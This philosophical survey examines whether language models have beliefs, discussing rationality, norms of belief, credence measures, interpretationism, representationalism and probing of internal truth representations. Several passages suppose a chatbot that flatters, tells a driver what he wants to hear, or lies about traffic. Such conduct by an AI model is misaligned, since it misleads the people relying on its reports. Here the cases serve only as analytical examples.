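It is also unclear what ChatGPT's evidence is. If it is the training text, then repeating a common error from that text may be a correct response to misleading evidence. If it is the conversation, then a chatbot that suggests another road after the driver mentions a traffic jam seems to have responded quite well. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, doubt that "evidence" yet has a clear meaning for language models, because the models don't perceive anything. This supports the first premise less than one might expect, because a system without evidence can't respond to evidence incorrectly either. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it.

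In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) answer Stoljar and Zhang by arguing that language models may have purely associative minds, and that if the models think at all, they probably think this way. In associative thinking, one thought brings on another without being a reason for it, as "salt" may bring "pepper" to mind. A mind that worked only like this would be arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational, so it would be a counterexample to the premise that thinkers are by nature rational.

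A person could accept everything Gottlieb and colleagues propose and still deny that language models have beliefs, because their reply may show only that models think. The colleague who learns that a lane is closed and concludes that there is a jam takes the closure as a reason to expect one. If a model moved from "lane closed" to "jam" only by association, as people move from salt to pepper, it would lack the responsiveness to evidence and the fit with other beliefs that philosophers often treat as typical of belief.

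Stoljar and Zhang's first premise concerns how one product behaves, so it needs a new defense as the product changes. It is easiest to defend for a bare text predictor, which will continue a conspiracy theorist's post with more conspiracy theory whatever the evidence. When a system searches for information, reads the results and revises its answer, the information it finds looks much more like evidence. Researchers can test how well the system responds to what it finds, and responding well would count against the premise.

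### Whether a model's states are supposed to be true

A language model might respond well to evidence and still lack beliefs, if a belief has to be the kind of state that is supposed to be true. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman sorts theories of belief into three groups by how they treat norms, meaning standards that a belief ought to meet. Theories in the first group deny that belief has any norms. "Mere constitutivist" theories accept a norm, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, perhaps in the way that moving diagonally is part of the concept of a chess bishop. Normativist theories hold that the norm has more force than this. She argues that if either constitutivism or normativism is true, language models cannot have beliefs or intentions, given their structure.

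Her conclusion depends on a condition that some philosophers reject. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, agrees that people sometimes ought to believe one thing rather than another, but holds that this always comes from more general considerations, such as moral or personal value. If he is right, this argument gives no reason to deny that models have beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues develop the argument in detail before replying to it. Like many philosophers, they take truth to be the standard of correctness for belief. Imagining has no such standard, since someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if he isn't one. For the internal states of a pretrained model, the standard seems to be whether they help predict the training text. The model may contain a representation of the world, but if a simpler, false representation predicted the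 text better, its falsehood would not be a defect by this standard.

Levinstein and Herrmann's reply about training goals does not defeat this version of the argument. They showed that tracking truth can be a good way to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues can agree and still say that a state that happens to be true because truth is useful differs from one that is supposed to be true. Hofweber and colleagues also grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's states represent the world. Philosophers who think that training on the form of words alone yields no meaning would deny this.

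Hofweber and colleagues reply that the argument covers only some models. In posttraining, human raters can reward truthful answers. Training then favours internal states that contribute to truthfulness, and truth can become part of those states' function. They think the same could happen if developers connected a model to a camera in the right way, or chose the training text because it was true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. They conclude that pretrained models generally don't have beliefs, but that models trained in these further ways "might well have beliefs".

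They acknowledge that raters reward answers that seem true to them, which may be false, but note that people face a similar problem because their senses show them how things appear. Developers can partly avoid the problem by training models on mathematics and programming tasks where software checks the answer, although accuracy on those tasks may not carry over to questions about traffic. A more serious difficulty is that posttraining also rewards other qualities, such as helpfulness and concision. If a flattering falsehood regularly earns a high rating, the state that produced it has done what training selected it to do. The function of a state may then vary with the kind of question.

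Even aiming clearly at truth would not be enough for belief. A thermometer is supposed to show the right temperature, but it believes nothing. Hofweber and colleagues have at most removed an obstacle to belief for some models. Whether they have answered Hernandez Flowerman's objection depends on where the norm of belief comes from. Training can supply the norm if it can come from a state's function. But if a believer has to recognise the norm and hold itself to it, rewarding accurate answers may not be enough, and the objection could still apply to systems that reason and use tools.

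### Strength of belief from the probability of "yes"

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a model's beliefs, if it has any, ought to be coherent. Logical coherence rules out believing both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. They think this norm applies to people because people learn about a world that contains no contradictions. A pretrained model learns from text full of contradictions, so reproducing them may be what it is supposed to do. Once posttraining has given the model the aim of truth, contradictory beliefs are a fault, because they can't all be true.

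There is a similar norm for degrees of belief, but applying it requires a way to get from the probability of a word to confidence in a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues propose what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. For any proposition p, they put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model and use the probabilities it gives to possible replies. The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because the model might also agree with "sure" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, and call the total as(p). The total for replies that disagree is ds(p). Since a model may also dodge the question, they leave out every other reply and define its credence as

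cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether there is a jam on the King's Road. It gives a probability of 0.30 to "yes", 0.15 to other ways of agreeing, 0.12 to "no", 0.03 to other ways of disagreeing, and 0.40 to replies such as "I can't check live traffic". The total probability of agreeing, as(p), is then 0.45 and the total probability of disagreeing, ds(p), is 0.15, so the credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no" as a practical approximation, which gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12), or about 0.71.

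The definition does not guarantee that these credences are coherent. The same model might have a credence of 0.45 when asked whether there is no jam, so that its two credences add up to 1.2. To explain why this is a fault, Hofweber and colleagues use a result that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. In this result, inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better.

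| Credence in a jam | Credence in no jam | Score if there is a jam | Score if there is no jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The credences in the second row add up to 1, and they score better whether or not there is a jam. Joyce showed that incoherent credences can always be improved on in this way. Anyone who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid incoherence, but a model pretrained only to match its training text does not.

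This also makes incoherence in a chatbot hard to interpret. The model may be failing to meet the standard that posttraining gave it, or it may be reproducing contradictions in its pretraining text. Hofweber and colleagues say that telling these explanations apart requires training models on text whose coherence the researchers control.

The formula doesn't show that a model has beliefs, since it also gives a number for pretrained models, which Hofweber and colleagues think generally have none. They present it as a measure of how strongly a model believes something, assuming it has beliefs, and apply it only to beliefs the model reveals in its answers. It would fail for a model that could lie, because such a model would give a high probability to an answer it believed to be false. The probability of "yes" may also be high for reasons unrelated to confidence, for example because raters liked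 agreeable answers.

Systems that write out their reasoning before answering raise a further problem. The probability of an immediate "yes" may differ greatly from the probability of a "yes" after the system has worked through the question or consulted a traffic service. It isn't feasible to add up the probabilities of every passage of reasoning that ends in "yes", but someone could run the system many times and count how often it gives that answer. If the system looks up the traffic in each run, the count will partly measure what the traffic service reported.

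## The view that belief is whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict and make sense of what it does. By contrast, most arguments against belief in language models assume that a believer needs more than the right behaviour, such as contact with the world or states that are supposed to be true. Interpretationism still doesn't automatically imply that machines have beliefs, since Davidson, who denied that dogs have beliefs, was an interpretationist too.

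### From the thermostat to the intentional stance

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. He thought it legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Although he attributed mental qualities even to simple machines, he was strict about which ones they have. A thermostat can believe only that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. He declined to discuss the objection that a machine must have some further quality before it can have any mental qualities at all.

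McCarthy's argument applies even when we know how the machine works. He gives six reasons for talking about a program's beliefs even if a programmer has its complete listing and could in principle simulate every step. For example, the simulation may be a billion times too slow, and some general statements about how the program behaves can't be established by any finite number of simulations. The programmer may also find a fault faster by asking what the program falsely believes. Developers of a language model are in the same position, since they have all of its weights. If a coding assistant keeps calling Windows functions on a Linux machine, they can work out what to fix from the description "it thinks it's on Windows", but not from a list of weights.

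These reasons all concern the limits of the people who study machines, so they show that talk of belief is useful but not that it is true. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if treating it as a rational agent yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, but we would have to go back to physics if someone filled the clock with liquid helium. From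 the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett starts by attributing to the system every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. The colleague who has just driven down the King's Road knows that it is jammed, and it would take a very good explanation to persuade anyone that she hadn't noticed. Attributing a false belief also requires an explanation, which usually begins with true beliefs. For example, the driver's false belief that the road is clear comes from his true belief that the colleague told him so.

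Dennett considers attributions of belief objectively right or wrong, because the patterns they describe are real. In a story excerpted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines a Martian who can calculate every physical movement on Earth but has no notion of belief. When an Earthling correctly predicts what people will do from what they want and think, the Martian finds it marvellous and inexplicable. Someone who computed each token of a chatbot's answer from its weights would be in a similar position. An interpretationist can therefore agree that a chatbot predicts the next token and still say that it has beliefs, just as a person has both neurons and beliefs.

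### Applying the view to a chatbot

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. On this view, a model has beliefs and desires if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well, and it doesn't have to be conscious. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, explains how beliefs and desires depend on each other. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version in which, according to a comment on pauldfr's newsletter, each conversation is an agent with its own beliefs and desires. An observer then doesn't have to find one set of beliefs and desires that fits everything a model writes across all its conversations.

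To apply this view, an observer proposes some beliefs and desires, works out what a system with them would do, and compares the result with what rival descriptions predict. Suppose a chatbot has just read on a traffic service that the King's Road is jammed, and it tells a driver so when he asks about the road. He then asks it to play Reg, a cabbie who is wrong about every road in London, and as Reg it says the King's Road is clear. During the game, he asks it to book him a real taxi home.

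| Proposed description | Direct answer | Reg's answer | Route of the real taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes the road is jammed and wants to do what the driver asks | Jammed | Clear | Avoids the King's Road |
| It believes whatever its current character believes and wants to do what the driver asks | Jammed | Clear | Takes the King's Road |
| It has no beliefs and continues the text in a likely way | Jammed | Clear | Could be either |

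All of these descriptions fit both answers, so the false answer is no evidence that the chatbot lacks the belief or has lost it. It may even be weak evidence of a belief, because a character who is always wrong has to avoid the right answer. If Reg were guessing between "clear" and "jammed", he would get twenty roads out of twenty wrong only about once in a million games.

The taxi booking is more informative. If the chatbot books a route that avoids the King's Road, it has done what a system that still believed the road was jammed would do. The description of the chatbot as merely continuing text is compatible with either route, so neither choice gives it much support. One booking doesn't settle the question, and experiments would be needed to show how well such predictions do over many trials.

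A chatbot's design can be described as "developers trained it to give answers that raters like", and this predicts much of its behaviour, including flattery. A forum post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, therefore goes too far when it argues that neither physics nor design is enough to predict language models because in practice nobody can tell their outputs from a person's. But to predict the taxi's route, we have to add what the chatbot has read about the traffic and what it is trying to do for the driver, and these additions amount to something very like a belief and a desire.

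An interpretationist also needs enough behaviour to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein think text can provide it, since a person who acted only through text could still have beliefs. They cite experiments with bargaining games in which an early version of ChatGPT made higher offers after it had played the recipient. Coding agents are better evidence for their view, because these systems divide a task into steps, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails.

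They still leave the question open, pointing out that an agent's goals come from its user and that each session starts afresh. The first worry seems weak, since a taxi driver's destination also comes from the passenger. They take instability more seriously, because if small changes in wording change which goals best explain a model's behaviour, there may be no good interpretation to find. One reply is that each session produces a different agent, so a session on chess and another on poetry needn't share any aims.

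### Belief*, quasi-belief and full belief

Interpretationism is one form of what Schwitzgebel calls superficialism in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. A superficialist thinks that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, and not on brain states or the deep structure of the mind. If only outward behaviour counts as surface, then a figure of solid balsa wood that always acted exactly like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous would also find them hideous.

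Schwitzgebel counts thoughts and feelings as part of the surface, along with behaviour. On his view, finding the dungarees hideous means being disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to think less of a friend's taste for buying them, and to feel revolted at the sight of them. He compares belief to extraversion, which depends on how someone tends to act and feel, whatever goes on in their neurons. These tendencies hold only when other things are equal. A method actor preparing to play a man who loves plaid may suppress them all and still find the dungarees hideous, and a superficialist could treat the chatbot's performance as Reg in the same way.

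Because feelings are part of belief on this account, a system without consciousness would be at best an in-between case. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether machines are conscious, so he proposes a second concept, belief*, that leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it does the following:

- It consistently says so in reply to a direct question.
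- It often says so, or writes things consistent with it, when the fact is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies it, denies what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know.
- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing.
- It keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models of that time probably had beliefs* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not about the positions of elements. Those models are now dated, but anyone can apply his conditions to newer ones. He intends the conditions to be vague, and thinks an attribution need only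 be good enough for the purpose at hand.

The conditions above concern text, but he expects robots to make talk of belief hard to avoid. Suppose a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer, and someone secretly moves them. If the robot goes back to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them, people will naturally say that it believed the pills were there.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour would attribute that belief to it. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define his new term. He can therefore say that chatbots quasi-believe many things, and use this to explain what they do, without deciding whether they believe anything. He accepts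 that in some areas they are too inconsistent to have even quasi-beliefs.

A system that quasi-believes something may also believe it in full, so "quasi-belief" doesn't name a lesser kind of belief. Here Chalmers differs from Schwitzgebel, who thinks that a system with belief* but no consciousness falls short of being a proper believer. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. The difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel to him like one of degree. Chalmers could answer that we can predict ELIZA better from a page of rules than by attributing desires to it. Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. Perhaps they must, but the programmer with the Linux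 machine can use quasi-beliefs to predict the model's behaviour before they do.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs and desires in the full sense. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the argument as starting from chatbots' ability to answer questions and make suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief. To get from these abilities to belief, one can add that regularly answering questions correctly seems to require knowing the answers, and that anyone who knows something believes it.

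A sceptic such as Shanahan would reject this argument's starting point, saying that BOT "answers" Alice only in a loose sense, much as a satnav answers the question of where to turn. Cappelen and Dever give him little reason to change his mind, because whether a chatbot answers in the strict sense is close to what he disputes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more modestly that people's habit of attributing beliefs and desires to models gives some reason to think the models have them, though other evidence could defeat it. The paper recommends more caution about claims of consciousness.

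### Thermostats and lookup tables

Many critics think interpretationism counts too many things as believers. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita raises this objection about artificial systems in particular. Dennett's own examples leave the view open to the objection, since he notes that the intentional strategy works on clams, thermostats and apple trees, which can be described as cautious about concluding that spring has come. It even works on lightning, which an electrician described to him as always wanting the best way to ground but sometimes being tricked into taking a worse one.

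*AI Wellbeing* (2025) replies, as interpretationists like Dennett do, that attributing beliefs to a thing must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because the rule "it switches the boiler on below 18 degrees" already predicts everything it will do. Nobody has a rule of that kind for a chatbot. This reply conflicts with McCarthy's view that a thermostat has three beliefs.

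A giant lookup table is a harder case. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made famous a hypothetical machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by finding the conversation so far and reading out what comes next. It would talk as well as a person, so attributing beliefs to it would predict its replies just as well, yet most people feel that it believes nothing. Nobody could build it. If each token leaves a hundred sensible choices for the next, there are 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, conversations of only fifty tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine can still be a counterexample to a claim about what belief is, even though it could never exist.

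An interpretationist can accept the table as a believer, as a strict behaviourist accepts the balsa-wood figure. The alternative is what *AI Wellbeing* calls supplemented interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough only if certain background conditions also hold. One such condition might be that the system works out its answers rather than just retrieving them. This would exclude the table, but behaviour alone would no longer settle whether a system has beliefs, and we would also have to examine how it produces its answers.

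Actual networks don't seem to be lookup tables. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used to add hours on a clock. At first it got every sum in its training set right and did badly on others, as a table would. With more training it learned a general method and lost the memorised answers. Another network was trained on games of the board game Othello that used only three of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on games that began with the fourth. Both were small networks trained on one narrow task, so they show what training can produce but not how much a large chatbot has memorised.

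### Which belief a model has

Even if some set of beliefs explains a chatbot's behaviour, it may be unclear which set. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considered himself Dennett's ally but began his list of disagreements with the indeterminacy of content, the lack of a definite answer about exactly what someone believes. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, approaches chatbots by considering people's reasons for talking. People ask questions because they want to know something, and they have their own reasons for answering. A chatbot's reason for answering is often hard to identify.

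Suppose a language model tells a driver that the King's Road is jammed. It may believe this and want to inform him, or it may believe that he wants to hear this and want to please him. Since most drivers want the truth, both descriptions predict the same answer nearly every time. The driver still has good reason to care which is correct, because under the second the answer depends on what the model believes he wants to hear rather than on the traffic.

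An observer can tell the two explanations apart by making the truth unwelcome. The driver might say that he has promised to be home by six and badly needs the road to be clear. If the chatbot still reports a jam, the simple explanation that it says what he wants to hear fails. Even if it reports the jam because it believes he wants to hear whatever is true, it can't please him without a view on whether the road is jammed. It therefore still has the belief about traffic, together with a different motive.

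If the chatbot gives in and says that the road is clear, that supports the explanation that it is trying to please the driver. This explanation still credits it with beliefs, including one about the driver. Goldstein and Levinstein use this point in a second reply to the worry about instability. A model whose answers vary may have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case the variation is a sign of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. The reply works only if the observer can say beforehand which answer will please, because otherwise any answer would fit the explanation.

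Other pairs of descriptions are harder to tell apart. A chatbot that reports a traffic jam might believe there is one and want to inform the driver, or believe the road is clear and want to mislead him. Because interpretationists define beliefs and desires in terms of each other, a change in one can offset a change in the other. Dennett's rules help identify the belief, since the chatbot has read that there is a jam and nothing explains why it would think otherwise. They help less with the desire. For people, Dennett starts from a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Nobody has such a list for chatbots, and their training can reward both accuracy and approval.

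Putting a belief into words can also make it look more exact than it is. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer could name a number, but he never wanted that exact number. Likewise, if a chatbot puts the chance of a traffic jam at 87% because the driver demanded a figure, it may have no belief that precise.

If two descriptions would fit all possible behaviour equally well, an interpretationist can say that neither is uniquely correct. This is easy to accept when the question is whether the chatbot's belief is about the whole King's Road or only the stretch that the traffic service covers, but much harder when the question is whether the chatbot is trying to inform the driver or mislead him.

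## The view that belief is an internal state with a certain role

Representationalists, including the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that someone believes the road is jammed only if she has an internal state that represents the road as jammed and plays the role of a belief in her thinking. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every situation and differ in what they believe. On this view, there is a fact inside the chatbot about whether it is trying to inform the driver or mislead him, even if both descriptions fit everything it could ever do. A representationalist can also deny that the balsa-wood figure believes anything, however lifelike its behaviour.

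On this view, a state's role matters as much as its content. A novelist can imagine a jam on the King's Road, and a driver can dread one, without either believing that there is one. Philosophers often speak of sentences in a "belief box". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that this metaphor only marks the assumption that believing a claim works differently from supposing or imagining it. To show that a chatbot has a belief in this sense, researchers would have to find a state with the right content and show that it responds to evidence and guides reasoning and action as beliefs do.

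### What makes a state about something

In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein compare language models with the main philosophical theories of what it takes for a state to represent something.

Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability of p. Researchers look for such information in a network with a probe, a small classifier that receives the network's activations but not the text that produced them. The best-known case is a small network that learned Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank,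 with an error rate of only 1.7%.

Carrying information is a weak requirement, since even smoke carries information about fire. It also makes it hard to explain how people can have false beliefs. If a state can carry the information that the road is jammed only when the road is certain to be jammed, it can never carry that information falsely. Dretske allowed for mistakes by tying what a state represents to the information it carried while the system was learning.

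A probe may also find information that the network never uses. The Othello network's activations might preserve only the list of moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could have learned to compute the board from that list. Fodor required representations to have causal powers, and researchers can test for these by editing the activations. When they changed what the Othello network's activations indicated about a square, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even where those moves were illegal on the real one. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite work on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers traced how the model combined separately stored facts to answer a question. The same internal features became active for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese.

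On some causal theories, what a state represents depends on what produces it rather than on what it does. On these theories, a thought is about cats because cats cause thoughts of that kind. A model trained only on text has never encountered a cat, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations. They add that the causal connection can be indirect. For example, a drop in pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, so the reading represents the storm even though the storm doesn't cause it.

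This reply works for cats and probably for the King's Road itself, but it works for tonight's traffic jam only if a report of the jam is in the model's context window.

Structural theories compare a representation to a map, on which the distances between symbols mirror the distances between places. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, a text-only model, on grids filled with zeros and a single 1. After a few examples that named the position of the 1 and involved only north and east, the model could also answer questions about south and west, and it could adapt when they rotated the whole arrangement. Similarly, a few examples that matched shades of red to numerical codes helped it find the codes for blues. The model had evidently learned how directions and colours relate to each other. But structure alone doesn't settle what a state represents, because different things can share a structure,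 as two towns might share a street plan.

Teleosemantic theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, say that what a state represents depends on its function. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. On these theories, it represents such objects because toads that responded to them caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's states functions in much the same way, by keeping the weights that reduce prediction errors. Unlike genetic mutation, training doesn't change weights at random, but they see no reason why that should matter.

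It is less clear which function training gives a particular state. As long as people report jams truthfully, a state that tracks jams helps predict text about as well as one that tracks what people say about jams. Pretraining may therefore not determine which of the two the state represents, though posttraining that rewards true answers over popular ones might.

Fodor also thought that representations have to interact as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning, and models meet this requirement less well. Researchers probing Llama-2 found that its activations encode where places are and when events happened, but models have also done well on standard tests while their internal maps of a city's streets were incoherent. Even the Othello network may choose its moves partly by thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in these cases the representations exist but are very complex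 and depend heavily on context. If so, the failures are weak evidence against representation but somewhat stronger evidence against belief, because a believer should be able to use what she believes in unfamiliar contexts too. Systems can also meet the conditions to different degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly, and Goldstein and Levinstein claim only that language models meet them much better.

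### From representing to acting

Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether models have stable dispositions to act as a separate question. Lack of opportunity to act is no longer much of an obstacle. Besides coding agents, they mention PaLM-E, which connects a language model to a robot arm and can pick out a bag of potato chips on request. Instability is the more serious problem, and examining the model's internal states doesn't remove it. Suppose that a state representing a traffic jam affects the chatbot's route advice when the driver writes "Which way should I go?" but not when he writes "What's my best route?" The state may have the same content both times, but it would hardly be playing the role of a belief.

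They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that current posttraining produces shallow tendencies, which depend on the wording of the prompt, rather than real deliberation. Pretraining, posttraining, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence an agent, and there may be no settled order of priority among them. An agent that seems to pursue a goal may only be responding to whichever influence is strongest at the time.

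Goldstein and Levinstein concluded in 2026 that language models have robust internal representations, but they left open whether the models have robust dispositions to act, and so whether they have beliefs and desires. They had already called the evidence indecisive in 2024, and the coding agents they have since considered haven't settled the question for them. They expect representationalists to find it easier to answer than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because researchers often don't know what the numbers inside a network do.

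### Marking sentences as true

A chatbot might represent the King's Road as jammed because it has read a traffic report or because it is writing a story. To tell belief from mere representation, Herrmann and Levinstein look at whether the model internally marks sentences as true or false, or gives them some level of confidence, and uses these marks to determine what it writes. A probe for such marks is like a brain scan that shows whether a person believes the sentence she is reading.

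They illustrate the idea with a drawing. A real model's activations consist of thousands of numbers, but in the drawing there are only two, so each sentence is a dot on a page. True sentences are blue and false ones red. If the blue dots lie mostly to one side of the red ones, an arrow from red to blue may show the direction in which the model represents truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arrow has a length of 1 and points from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). A probe can then give a sentence with activations (x, y) the score

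0.8x + 0.6y

and read a positive score as "true". If "Umbrellas help keep people dry" is at (2, 1), it scores 2.2.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that such a representation has to meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the marks are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. In the drawing, blue and red dots must separate clearly along the arrow. Accuracy is required because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis made a similar assumption about interpreting people. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language must start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but not about harder questions, such as monetary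 policy.

But an accurate probe may be detecting something other than truth. Researchers have to test a probe on sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, and most such sentences are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected whether the model represents a sentence as widely believed would pass this test. It would then mislead people about the model's opinion on the disputed questions where they most want to know it, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

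Coherence means that the scores are consistent with one another. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get nearly the same score, and the denial of either should score very differently. A method that can measure the model's confidence that Paris is in France and its confidence that Proust was French should also be able to measure its confidence that both are true. Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for this requirement. Standard theories of rational belief require coherence, a measurement that changes with the phrasing is unreliable, and without coherence there is no single way that the model takes the world to be.

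Researchers can test whether a model's confidence levels are coherent without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 1. However, false claims can be coherent too. The claims that would be true if the King's Road never jammed are all consistent with one another, so an internal state that tracked truth in that imagined world would pass the test.

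A model's representation of truth is uniform if the same method of reading it works for different subjects. Suppose that truths about cities separate from falsehoods along the direction (0.8, 0.6), while truths about plants separate along (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so a statement's position along the second doesn't affect its score on the first, and a probe for cities couldn't separate truths from falsehoods about plants. If the representation is uniform, researchers can test a probe on subjects they know about and then use it to find out what the model represents as true about other subjects.

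The uniformity requirement is partly about what is useful to the people studying the model. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in a sense, though no single belief-like representation. Better methods could also reveal uniformity that simple probes miss. A model might assess "A and B" at a later layer than A or B alone, and a method that read the right layer for each could still work across subjects. Uniformity also isn't sufficient, because a representation of what is widely believed, rather than what is true, might work equally well for statements about cities and plants.

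Use means that the marks help determine the model's output in the way beliefs should. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a user who is about to go out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella because it will keep him dry. A researcher then moves the dot for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. With the invented numbers above, moving it four units back along the arrow takes it from (2, 1) to (−1.2, −1.4) and lowers its score from 2.2 to −1.8. If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it gives some protection, this is evidence that the mark helped determine its advice.

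Recommending the newspaper is better evidence than an arbitrary change in the model's answer would be. If the edit had simply damaged the model, it might have recommended the apple or written nonsense. A person who wanted to stay dry and thought that umbrellas didn't help would choose the newspaper.

Most cases are harder to test, because what a model should do with a belief also depends on its goals. A model whose goal is to inform the driver and one whose goal is to deceive him both do better if they are right about the traffic, but they will write different things. Many states that aren't beliefs also affect the output. If a researcher edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model becomes more likely to continue with "is" than "are", but nobody would call the plural marking a belief.

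A representation can meet each of the four requirements to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. They think attributing beliefs to a model is much less useful if none of its representations meet the requirements. Researchers have since tested several candidate representations, with mixed results. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a representation must also keep meeting the requirements over time. People's beliefs mostly last from one day to the next and change fairly predictably when they learn something, but it is less clear what to expect of a model during training or over a long conversation.

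Their list builds on three criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for deciding when a probe has found a model's representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way for its task, and they must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Herrmann and Levinstein match the first to their accuracy criterion and the second to their use criterion. They think truth needs no separate criterion for misrepresentation, since any model that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no counterpart on Harding's list. A belief that the road is jammed has to fit with other beliefs about the road, whereas nouns can be marked as plural independently of each other.

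### Accurate or merely reasonable

The accuracy requirement may be too strict for a model trained on bad evidence. Suppose developers trained a model entirely on traffic reports from faulty sensors, and every report showed the King's Road as clear. If the model marked "The King's Road is often jammed" as false, the mark would be wrong but reasonable given its evidence. People with bad evidence have false beliefs, but these are still beliefs. It might therefore be better to require that a model's marks be reasonable, given its evidence, than that they be accurate. Lewis's own principle of interpretation was closer to this, since he thought we should attribute to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training.

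Herrmann and Levinstein find this position tenable but impractical, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet, while anyone can check whether it is right about Paris. They add that true beliefs, rather than merely reasonable ones, explain success. They allow that reasonableness may be the better test for models trained on specially prepared text.

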